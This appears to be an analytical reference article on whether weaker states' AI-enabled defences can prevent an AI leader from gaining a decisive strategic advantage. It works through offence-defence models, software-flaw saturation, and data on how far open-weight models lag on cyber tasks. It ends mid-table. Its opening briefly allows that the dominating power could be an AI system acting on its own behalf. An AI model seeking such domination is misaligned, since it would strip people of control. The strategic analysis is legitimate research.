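# Can weaker states' AI defences stop an AI leader from dominating them?

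## What a decisive strategic advantage is and what would block it

A decisive strategic advantage is "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient" to achieve complete world domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the phrase this meaning in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human ability. In its fifth chapter, he considers whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the same definition. The holder of the advantage might be a state, a company or an AI system acting on its own behalf. Here, the leader is whoever has the most capable AI, and the followers are those behind.

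The term reflects a fear that AI able to do most human work, including research, would turn a lead in AI into a lead in wealth and technology, and then into a lead in arms. The belief that such an advantage is possible has consequences even if it is wrong. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that might motivate the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that the race would raise the risk of war between great powers. States behind in AI that want to avoid both war and domination need to know whether defences of some fixed strength would protect them, or whether only staying close to the leader in AI would.

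Whether a lead is decisive depends on what opponents can do about it. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The power to destroy opponents is also different from the power to dominate them. A longer version of the entry suggests that domination may require safety from both present and future attacks, and a country does not have that safety if the enemies it can destroy can also destroy it.

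Later writers have defined the advantage by what its holder must be able to do. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale's test is whether a power can freeze its rivals' technology while its own keeps advancing, reasoning that such a power would eventually dominate them. The test also requires a "plausible political will" to use the advantage, since a weapon that would kill 99 percent of humanity might suit a terrorist group but be useless to a democracy. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals, define the advantage more strictly, as the ability to get one's way "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. They think it unclear whether anyone could reach it, because the holder would first have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level.

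Under these definitions, whether a state has the advantage depends partly on how much it would lose in winning. Bostrom's definition leaves those losses out, and there is some merit in considering them separately, as Delaney does in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). For Delaney, a state with a decisive advantage has a negligible chance of failing to get what it wants from any adversary. A state with an *overwhelming* advantage can also get it with negligible losses to itself. A United States with only a decisive advantage might still leave China alone, because a confrontation would divert resources from America's own explosive growth, forfeit the gains from trade and, if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived, put American cities at risk.

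The early Cold War shows how much the two can differ. For some years after 1945, as Pimpale recounts, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and senior officers argued for a preventive war. Eisenhower recoiled from the expected number of dead. The American advantage may not even have been decisive. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant objected that the Soviet Union had lost a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942 and recovered, so losing a few cities might not have defeated it. An overwhelming advantage would look more like a case Bostrom imagines, in which one nation disarms all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone.

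### Can a gradual lead become decisive?

Bostrom tied the chance of a decisive lead mainly to the speed of takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, many projects advance at the same time and none gains a decisive lead. If its length is somewhere in between, a modest head start can be enough. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human level to the point where its AI contributes most of its own further improvement, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month head start then reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the self-improvement point.

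In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, argued that a decisive advantage could also come from a gradual takeoff, meaning something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He reasoned that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead would probably have been enough to take over the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, the lead required would shrink in proportion, to between about four months and three years. Leads of that size are common among technology projects today. A project that kept its discoveries secret might hold such a lead for several years, and at some point during that time it would be able to dominate everyone else.

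Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that "my original argument was wrong", because of its step about keeping the lead. He pictures two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If a strong wind supplies nine tenths of both cars' acceleration, as public research might supply nine tenths of the leading project's new ideas, the distance still grows a little but the gap in time shrinks dramatically. For a project that produces only a small share of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century. Kokotajlo stands by the other disputed steps, that short leads would be enough and that they are common.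 He also thinks that a single corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably still gain a decisive strategic advantage.

The correction weakens the argument but does not quite refute it. One commenter asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the stock of ideas that only the leader has, rather than on its lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his own model janky. If power does depend on that stock of ideas, the leader's position improves even as its lead in time shrinks, and followers who are only months behind may be in more danger than that short gap suggests.

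The historical comparisons have another limit, which the retraction does not affect. They compare similar forces, such as an older fleet against a newer one, and the older side loses. But a defender can stop an attacker without matching its forces, and the comparisons do not test whether mines across a harbour mouth would have kept the newer ships out.

### Two views of defence

On the threshold view, some level of defence holds however strong the attacker becomes. A follower that reaches this level can ignore the leader's next model, at least for that kind of attack. On the relative view, only the gap between attacker and defender matters, so a strong enough attacker can break any fixed defence, and a follower has to keep improving for as long as the leader does.

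A good vaccine fits the threshold view, because it protects the person who has had it whether ten people in the city are infected or a million. In chess, the relative view fits better. The rating system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, so a player rated 400 points higher should take about 90 percent of the points, whether the two are club players or grandmasters. It is the gap that matters, so studying helps the weaker player only if the stronger one studies less.

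Both analogies have limits. A vaccine can fail against a new strain, so reaching its threshold protects against more of the same attack but perhaps not against a different one. And some games do have a safe level of skill. Anyone who has properly learnt noughts and crosses can force a draw against any opponent. Much of the disagreement about AI and defence is about whether a given kind of attack resembles a game with a safe level or one without.

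Delaney applies the relative view to the United States and China, arguing that "there is no discrete threshold for ASI" that would give supremacy to whichever country reached it a week early, and that "the gap in capabilities is what counts". If China's AI stayed nearly as good as America's, China would probably keep its standing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point with numbers. They write that advocates of racing seem to imagine some level of AI that lets its owner dominate anyone one level below. There may be no such level, and an owner of level-30 AI might be able to dominate rivals stuck at level 15 but not rivals just behind. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), on national AI capability and export controls, extends this reasoning to cyber defence, where the benefits of AI go to those who can "access, afford and operate" the most capable systems, so a state that loses access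 to them falls far behind.

Delaney, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, denies that there is a magic level of *attacking* capability. The threshold view is about a level of *defence*, so a person could consistently agree that no particular model lets its owner dominate the world and still believe that a good enough defence stops every model. The relative view therefore depends on an additional claim, that a sufficiently capable attacker always finds a way past a defence that doesn't improve. That claim may well be true for some kinds of attack and false for others, so it has to be checked for each kind. One of Delaney's own reasons for doubt, that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, fits the threshold view better.

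Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, came near the threshold view in the 2014 reading group. He wrote that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world at that time because the world was completely unprepared, but that he would be "quite surprised" if it were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible. In this picture, preparation protects people, and Christiano does not mention parity. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has since made a much broader case for putting defensive technology first.

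### Three ways to block domination

The most direct way to block a decisive advantage is to defeat the attack itself, for example by keeping an intruder out of a network or stopping an epidemic before it disables the country. People who ask whether defence can hold against superintelligence usually have this in mind. It is also the most demanding standard, because the defender has to succeed wherever the attacker might try.

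A follower can also deter an attack rather than block it, by threatening more harm than the leader would accept. Nuclear deterrence is the existing example. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, called it a key check on what even technologically very powerful states can impose on weaker ones. By definition, this kind of deterrence works against a decisive advantage but fails against an overwhelming one. Unlike a defence that blocks the attack, it also depends on what the attacker cares about. Pimpale observes that terrorists and dictators may value neither their own lives nor those of their citizens, and the gains from domination are so large that the threatened harm has to be large too. Patell and Guest see the same difficulty with promises of restraint, because a loss of reputation that would deter a government from breaking its word in ordinary politics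 might count for little against those gains.

Finally, a follower can lose a great deal, and become much weaker than the leader, but still survive as an independent power. Patell and Guest call it "trampling" when a country uses a decisive advantage to undermine another country's survival. Delaney's test for near-total disempowerment is that the Chinese Communist Party has lost power entirely or that China is no longer a great power. The second condition doesn't suit most countries, which have never been great powers. For them, the practical question is whether they still govern themselves and can refuse the leader's demands. Time matters more under this meaning than under the others. Patell and Guest point out that rivals might expect an American advantage to be temporary, because they would catch up in AI or gain some other strength. If the advantage is temporary, a follower only needs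 to hold out until it ends. But a country can also lose its independence without being attacked, if it comes to rely on the leader for essentials.

How hard any of this is depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning how easy attack is compared with defence for a given kind of conflict and given investments. The concept comes from military and strategic studies, where it compares what each side must invest to win (Murphy and Stone, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, 2025). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a shift toward defence makes harms less likely and less severe, and a shift toward offence does the reverse. People use the term loosely. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn finds it used for the stability of relations between states, the extent of damage, the scope for coercion and the difficulty of an operation. He considers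 it more useful to ask how AI will shift the balance than to ask which side it favours. The balance also varies from one field to another. For example, even a very capable AI for predicting the behaviour of proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker model (Pilz, Heim and Brown, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, 2023). Where attack is that much easier than defence, neither keeping up with the leader nor overtaking it would protect a follower.

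## When more defence makes attack futile: the mathematics of saturation

An offense-defense balance can shift because both sides spend more, even if neither invents anything new. The direction of the shift helps show whether the threshold view or the relative view fits a given kind of attack. The usual tool for working out the direction is a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success based on what each side invests. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya note that economists apply these functions to contests ranging from tournaments and sports to armed conflict.

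The threshold view is right if, once the defender's investment D exceeds some value, the attacker's expected success stays close to zero however large the attacker's investment A becomes. The relative view is right if no such value exists. Formulas of both kinds exist, so the question is which kind resembles the conflict at hand.

### Contests with no safe level

In the best-known formula, the ratio form, the attacker wins with probability A/(A+D), where A is the attacker's spending and D is the defender's. Only the ratio of the two matters, so there is no threshold of defence spending above which attack becomes futile. An attacker who outspends the defender ten to one wins about 91 percent of the time, whether the sums are ten million against one million or ten billion against one billion. To hold the attacker's chances down to 10 percent, the defender has to spend nine times as much as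 the attacker, whatever the attacker spends.

A more general version raises both investments to a power, m, so the attacker's chance of winning is A^m/(A^m + D^m). Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, calls this exponent the mass effect parameter. An attacker who invests ten times as much as the defender wins about 76 percent of the time if m is one half, and 99 percent if m is two. As m grows without limit, the formula approaches Lanchester's equations of military combat, in which the larger force (adjusted for fighting effectiveness) is certain to win. The exponent changes how much a lead helps, but the attacker's chance still depends only on the ratio of the two investments.

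Hirshleifer himself proposed using the difference between the defender's investment, D, and the attacker's, A. The attacker's chance of winning is then 1/(1 + exp(k(D − A))), where k sets how sharply the odds respond. Under this formula, a side that invests nothing still keeps some chance of winning or some share of the prize. Hirshleifer thought it suited conflicts with refuges, imperfect information and victors who tire. It gives followers better odds in small contests. With k at 0.04, an attacker with 10 units against 1 wins only 59 percent of the time, but an attacker with 100 units against 10 wins 97 percent. If the difference form is right, a follower whose investment grows at the same percentage rate as the leader's becomes steadily less safe.

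Choosing one of these formulas means assuming the relative view. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) makes this assumption, because it applies a version of the ratio form to AI and cybersecurity. In Bono's model, the attacker's AI makes attacks more potent and also wears down existing defences, because attackers direct their effort at whatever the defender has deployed. If the defender is good at detection, for example, the attacker invests in evasion. A defender who spreads a budget over more and more systems ends up with almost no protection on each, unless warning signs from one system help to detect attacks on the others. If those signs are fully shared, the number of systems makes no difference.

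Bono's point about adaptation is serious, because a defence that worked last year can fail this year without anyone having weakened it. Bono also doubts that defenders can escape this by using AI to attack their own systems first, since they still have to fix each flaw they find without breaking the system. But the formula includes no point at which the defender's work is complete, so it cannot be used to test whether such a point exists.

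### Flaws that run out

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, looked at contests where such a point does exist. They objected to describing the balance as a single ratio, because the ratio can change as spending grows. An attacker who needs three million dollars to beat a defender who has spent one million may not need exactly six million to beat one who has spent two million. Suppose the defender is building a wall along its border. A wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because the attacker can go round half a wall.

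Their clearest case is the search for software flaws. A zero-day is a flaw known to an attacker but not to those who could fix it, so an attacker gains one by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose that a system has N flaws, that no new ones appear, and that each side finds one flaw per unit of effort until none are left. The attacker then finds min(N, A) flaws, meaning A or N, whichever is smaller. The defender finds min(N, D), which leaves a fraction (N − min(N, D))/N that the defender doesn't know about. If the two searches are independent, each of the attacker's flaws has that chance of being a zero-day. The expected number of zero-days is therefore

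E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

For a system with 10 flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Defender's effort (D) | Zero-days for an attacker with equal effort | Zero-days for an attacker with ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When the two sides are evenly matched, more effort by both helps the attacker at first. If each side finds only one or two flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so further searching mostly gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. The number of exploitable flaws peaks at 2.5, when each side puts in 5 units of effort. Beyond that, the defender has usually found whatever the attacker finds, and at 10 units each, no exploitable flaws remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

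For a follower facing a leader, the last column matters more. An attacker with ten times the defender's effort has found all 10 flaws by the time the defender has spent 1 unit, and from then on it holds only the ones the defender has missed. An attacker with a hundred times the effort would do no better. At D = 5 both attackers would hold five zero-days, and at D = 10 both would hold none. The D = 10 case is defensive saturation, the purest form of the threshold view. The defender fully covers its attack surface (all the points at which someone can attack it), so further attacking effort gains nothing.

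Getting most of the way to saturation may help a defender surprisingly little. If any single flaw would let an attacker do all the damage it wants, a defender who has fixed nine flaws out of ten is no safer from the tenfold attacker than one who has fixed none. More defence does increase the effort an attacker needs to expect one zero-day. The attacker needs 2 units when the defender uses 5, 5 units when the defender uses 8, and 10 units when the defender uses 9. If the defender uses more than 9, no amount of effort is enough.

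The threshold can also be very far off. If a system has 10,000 flaws, and a defender finds 1,000 of them while an attacker finds 10, the attacker can expect nine zero-days, even though the defender has done a hundred times as much work. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a similar argument by Eric Rescorla, who claimed in 2005 that finding flaws does defenders little good because attackers would rarely have found the same ones. Their own model supports Rescorla's claim when effort is low and contradicts it when effort is high. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, also concluded from mathematical models that better flaw discovery could help attackers more than defenders, though they thought that deploying patches faster might matter more than automating the writing of exploits or patches. Murphy and Stone point out that saturation protects only those who invest in defence.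 Whether real software has few enough flaws for AI to find them all is an empirical question.

### Fronts, gaps and beaches

The same pattern appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion. The front has a fixed number of points where the attacker might strike. Advancing troops are more exposed than troops behind cover, so the attacker needs a local advantage to break through at any point, three to one by an old rule of thumb. Each side can usefully pack only so many troops into one place before they obstruct each other and make an easy target for artillery. The defender doesn't know where the attacker will strike, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates its troops at as many points as it can fill to that limit.

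When both armies are small, the defender's line is thin and a massed attack breaks it. As both armies grow, the line thickens, but the attack can't get any stronger once the attacker has as many troops at one point as that point can hold. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a line of ten points, where an attacker must outnumber the defender by more than two to one at some point to break through. If one unit is the most that a point can hold, a defender with five units can put half a unit at each point. The attacker can then reach two to one but not exceed it, so in the model it can't break through, whether it has 50 units or 500. The defender doesn't have to fill the line, because fighting from cover halves the force it needs.

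This threshold is less reliable than the one for software, because a defender has to hold a line repeatedly but only has to fix a software flaw once. The model covers a single round of fighting, and an attacker with 500 units would presumably send a second wave soon after the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge that their general framework omits repeated waves and reinforcements. They expect that adding them would not usually change the pattern, but they had not explored this in depth.

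Garfinkel and Dafoe's historical examples are about gaps in defences. France's Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications along part of its eastern border, did not extend along the border with Belgium, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of this when it invaded in 1940. They think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources. With the extra money, Germany would have bought more tanks, but France might have closed the gap.

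In Normandy in 1944 the positions were reversed. The Allies ran a long disinformation campaign about where they would land, so the German army spread its forces across many plausible sites. Even with a lopsided advantage on the beaches, the Allies struggled and took several times as many casualties as the defenders. They also seem to have been close to the limit of how many troops they could usefully concentrate, as Sword Beach was seriously congested. If both sides had had far larger forces, Germany could have defended every plausible site better, while the Allies could not have fitted many more troops onto the beaches. With far smaller forces on both sides, the Allies might have been unable to land an army big enough for its task.

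### Which attacks a defender can saturate

Garfinkel and Dafoe draw four conditions from these cases. Together, the conditions are enough to produce the pattern, but it might also occur in a conflict that doesn't meet all of them.

1. Full coverage of a point makes attack there nearly worthless. A flaw that the defender has found and fixed is no use to anyone.
2. Some achievable level of investment gives full coverage of every point.
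3. At some lower level of investment there are gaps, and the attacker can get something worthwhile through at least one of them.
4. The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any point.

The condition about gaps explains why attackers gain at first. A follower that only wants to know whether a safe level exists can ignore this condition and check the others. Of these, the possibility of full coverage is usually the one in doubt.

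Missile defence probably fails on exactly that condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires D interceptors at A incoming missiles, sharing them out evenly. Each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target, and each missile that survives has a probability Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose that interceptors work half the time, every surviving missile hits, and the ship fires two interceptors at each missile. A quarter of the missiles get through, so ten missiles produce 2.5 hits on average and a hundred produce 25, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors at the larger salvo. If the attacker then doubles its salvo to 200 missiles and the ship still has only 200 interceptors, the attacker scores 100 hits. When both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at every scale.

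To saturate this attack surface, the ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors across every path a missile could take. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible even with an unlimited supply, because the interceptors would interfere with and destroy one another. A ship also has limited room to store and launch them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think that using drones to defend against other drones has a better chance of reaching saturation. Drones in a swarm can coordinate their movements closely, hover in a fixed region, and deal with several attackers one after another, so a large enough swarm might fill the air around a target. They call this plausible but far from certain. Their analysis assumes that the defender relies mainly on its own drones, and it would matter less if the defender relied mainly on guns or other weapons. Growing swarms on both sides would help the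 attacker at first, before the defence reached saturation.

### Correlated discoveries and new flaws

The software model assumes that the two sides search for flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that highly optimised AI tools might instead tend to find the same flaws, and they show that this would favour the defender. In the extreme case, where both sides always found flaws in the same order, an attacker who searched as hard as the defender would never find a flaw the defender had missed, however hard they both searched.

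There is some evidence that AI searches overlap. In *PROBE* (2026), for a typical type of bug, repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with one another about six times as much as with the bugs in a human reference set. But the overlap is incomplete: in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), 38 of 265 confirmed flaws were each found by only one model.

Correlation between the two sides' searches helps the defender less against a much stronger attacker. In the ten-flaw example, when the defender spends 5, an attacker ten times as strong finds every flaw. The defender has found only five, so the attacker holds the other five as zero-days whether the two sides search independently or in the same order. Using similar tools therefore protects a follower from its equals but not from a leader that can search the whole system.

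The other simplification is that no new flaws appear. In practice, developers keep introducing flaws as they add code. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that saturation then depends on how fast defenders find flaws. They conclude that defence would have a decisive advantage if tools let defenders find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) gives conditions under which a defender eventually closes off every attack. The paper studies the defence of AI systems, but its reasoning applies to any list of possible attacks. Suppose that each round of testing has at least a fixed chance, ε, of revealing each attack that is still open, that the defender's repairs work, and that later updates don't undo them. If the list has N attacks, the probability that any remains open after t rounds is at most N(1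 − ε)^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. The defender is therefore certain to finish eventually, but this can take a very long time if ε is small.

A defender can close all open attacks much sooner if each repair blocks a whole family of related attacks. If there are 100 open attacks and each round of testing samples one of the 100 at random, a defender that repairs only the sampled attack needs about 519 rounds on average to close them all. If the attacks fall into ten families of ten and each repair closes a family, the average falls to about 29 rounds.

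If the list of attacks keeps growing, Majumdar and Chavan can prove only the weaker result that the defender eventually covers each attack. It may never have all of them covered at once. This offers a follower little reassurance, because a persistent attacker needs only one attack that is still uncovered.

Contrary to the relative view, a follower that keeps level with the leader can still lose its protection as both sides' capabilities grow. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws that arrive at random and wait in a queue for patching, while the number of attackers exploiting each one may grow. In its main model, the expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both the defender's rate of discovery and its spare patching capacity (the rate at which it can patch minus the rate at which flaws arrive).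 In a numerical example, the AI capabilities of attack and defence are multiplied by the same factor. Patching keeps up, but the attackers' growth rate overtakes the rate of discovery, and the expected number of exploits becomes infinite.

A defender who cannot cover everything might still make attack unprofitable. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a race for a single flaw, in which the attacker gives up once

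discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (value to the attacker × attacker's search productivity) / cost of attacker's effort

This gives a threshold, but a different one for each attacker. If the leader's AI becomes ten times as productive at searching, the follower has to raise the product on the left tenfold, for instance by making both discovery and repair about 3.2 times as fast. If the follower has just reached the threshold and stops improving, the formula gives an attacker four times as productive as before a 50 percent chance of getting in, and one a hundred times as productive a 90 percent chance. A more valuable prize raises the threshold in the same way, and the prize is very large for a leader that seeks world domination. So deterrence by making attack unprofitable fits the relative view, even though saturation of a fixed list does not.

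### If the leader can find what the follower cannot

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, the leader and the follower differ only in how much effort they can put into finding flaws. Both can find all N flaws if they search long enough. An AI leader may have a different kind of advantage, because its AI models may find flaws that weaker ones miss however many times they search. The extension below is original to this reference.

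Suppose that the follower's AI can find 100 of the flaws in a system, and that the leader's AI can find those 100 and 30 more. After the follower has found and fixed everything it can, those 30 flaws stay open, even if it multiplies its effort by a thousand. In the terms of Majumdar and Chavan's proof, the follower's chance of discovering each of these flaws is zero, so the guarantee that it will finish does not apply.

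Current models do differ in this way. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight models on 265 real code changes that had introduced security flaws. The best four models found about half of the flaws that few other models found, while each of the other four found at most one in five.

Fixing a flaw protects the follower from the leader only if the leader's AI could find that flaw. If the leader's AI could not find 20 of the follower's 100 flaws, 50 of the leader's 130 would stay open instead of 30. Followers could narrow the gap by pooling models, since different models miss different flaws. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tested models on 95 real flaws that AI had discovered, the best single model found 65 in four passes, while all ten models together found 85.

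A defender can also close some flaws without finding them, because repairing a whole family of flaws removes the hidden ones along with those already found. The figure of 30 is calculated as if the follower had to find each flaw separately, so it is the worst case for a given pair of models. Repairing flaws by family would lower it, but it would reach zero only if none of the leader's extra flaws were of a wholly new type.

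The invasion model rests on a similar unstated assumption, that both armies face the same limit on concentration. In the earlier example, a defender with five units spread over ten points was safe from an attacker of any size. If new technology lets only the attacker pack twice as many troops into each point, the attacker can break the line wherever it concentrates them, and the defender needs ten units to be safe again. Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling result covers only increases in how much each side invests. They recognise that technology can also change the terms of a conflict or create a new form of conflict, and a leader in AI would probably do all three.

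Defence can therefore saturate, as the threshold view requires, only if there is a limit to what stronger attackers can find and the follower can cover everything within that limit. The ten-flaw model has such a limit because no attacker, however capable, can find an eleventh flaw.

If there is a ceiling on the number of flaws to find, a follower can become safe without ever catching up. Suppose a system has 140 flaws, successive generations of the leader's AI can find 100, 130, 139 and then all 140, and the follower is always one generation behind. The number of flaws that only the leader can find falls from 30 to 9 to 1 to 0, and stays at 0 whatever the leader builds next. Now suppose there is no ceiling and each generation finds 30 percent more flaws than the one before, so that the leader finds 100, 130, 169 and then 220. The follower is still one generation behind, but the number that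 only the leader can find goes from 30 to 39 to 51 and keeps rising.

The first follower becomes safe only at the end of its sequence. Until then, each new generation of the leader's AI exposes flaws that the follower cannot find until it obtains and uses the same capability.

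## How soon followers get the defensive AI they need

How long a follower stays vulnerable to each new generation of the leader's AI depends on how quickly the leader's capabilities spread. In the model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, they spread because training an AI model to any given standard keeps getting cheaper. For example, training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but $5 by 2021. Costs fall because better chips supply more computation (compute) per dollar and better algorithms need less compute for the same result.

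Every improvement of this kind makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the *access effect*). It also lets developers get more performance from a given budget, so the biggest spenders move ahead as well (the *performance effect*). Pilz, Heim and Brown illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual who all want the same capability. The investor gets it first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual has it, the other two can train models that perform far better.

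The paper's figures give a rough estimate of the lag. The compute that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of training to a given accuracy about every 6.5 months. A follower that spends half as much as the leader would then be about 6.5 months behind, and one that spends a tenth as much would be about 22 months behind. The lag grows if leaders raise their spending faster than followers do, as they have in practice. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leaders have also become reluctant to publish their algorithms, which lengthens the lag. A follower can shorten it by stealing a leading model, or by downloading one if its developer has made it public.

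Followers catch up on tasks that have a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader gains almost nothing from a better program, while the access effect keeps bringing others up to the same level. In a zero-sum contest, however, only being better than the opponent counts. In algorithmic trading, for example, a marginally faster trader can take the profit no matter how fast the slower one has become. In defence, searching through a finite list of software flaws has a ceiling, but spotting an intruder who uses AI to stay hidden looks more like trading.

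Pilz, Heim and Brown mostly have a responsible leader in mind. They hope leading developers will use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to build defences against the people who will get it later. If the leader is the attacker, followers are in most danger during that same period.

### How far behind followers are

The best evidence on how far followers lag behind the leader comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A follower with enough hardware can run the best of these, so its AI never has to be further behind than that model is.

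In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models with closed models, whose parameters stay private, on cyberattack tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each new open-weight model to a closed model that performs about as well, then counts the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched closed models from February, a lag of four months. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got about as far as a closed model from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. AISI treats the network simulations as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, but they are more like the attacks a government would fear.

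AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that had brought some of the largest jumps it had ever seen. By the autumn, Z.ai's next open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had come close. It scored 160 on the cybersecurity index of the research group Epoch AI, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading closed models had since reached 171, and some of the scores come from only a few tests. Epoch's study *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry 2026) put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Earlier in the year, The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research had found a similar cyber lag of about 5.7 months.

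General benchmarks show shorter lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so the gap did not narrow. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a combined index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a follower that refused to run a Chinese model had to accept almost twice the lag.

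Raschka's figures also show that the lag depends on when one measures it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. AISI measures the lag on release day, when it is shortest. Epoch's figure is for mid-October, when GLM-5.3 had been out since August, which may explain why Epoch found no narrowing since AISI's estimate of four to seven months.

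All of these lags are between released models, but a leader bent on domination would use its best model, released or not. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leader's best model spends three months in the laboratory before release, a measured lag of six months is really nine. Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the discussion site LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, which creates a smaller error in the other direction. On balance, the true lag behind a secretive leader is probably longer than the published figures.

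### From a lag to a window of vulnerability

A capable model protects nobody until it has found the weak points and someone has repaired them. The window of vulnerability is the period in which the leader can use a new capability and followers have not yet deployed a defence:

window of vulnerability = lag + deployment time

Suppose the follower lags the leader by 6 months and deployment takes 4 months. If the leader gains a new capability at the start of January, the follower gets it at the start of July and finishes its repairs at the start of November, so the window is 10 months. For nuclear forces, which can take years to adapt, the window could be far longer.

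The leader has to prepare and act within those ten months. According to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), by the American security think tank CNAS, sophisticated cyber operations have required months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. CNAS gives this as a reason why cyberattacks played a relatively modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. A leader that needed a year to prepare would be too late. But CNAS also expects that AI could eventually run entire attacks at machine speed, and a leader that needed only one month to prepare would have nine months left to act.

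The leader will also keep gaining new capabilities. If it gains one every 12 months, the follower in this example is vulnerable for ten months of each year and safe for two. If it gains one every six months, each period of vulnerability begins before the last one ends, so the follower is never safe. The follower gets safe periods only if it can defend against each new capability before the next one arrives, and it can become permanently safe only if the leader's advances reach a ceiling.

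As with Kokotajlo's two cars, a constant lag can hide a growing gap. AISI tracks cyber ability by a model's time horizon, meaning the length of task it can reliably complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. As Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. Its estimate the previous November had been eight months. If capability doubles every T months, a leader that is L months ahead has 2^(L/T) times the follower's capability:

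| Capability doubles every | Leader's multiple after a 6-month lag | Leader's multiple after a 10-month window |
|---|---|---|
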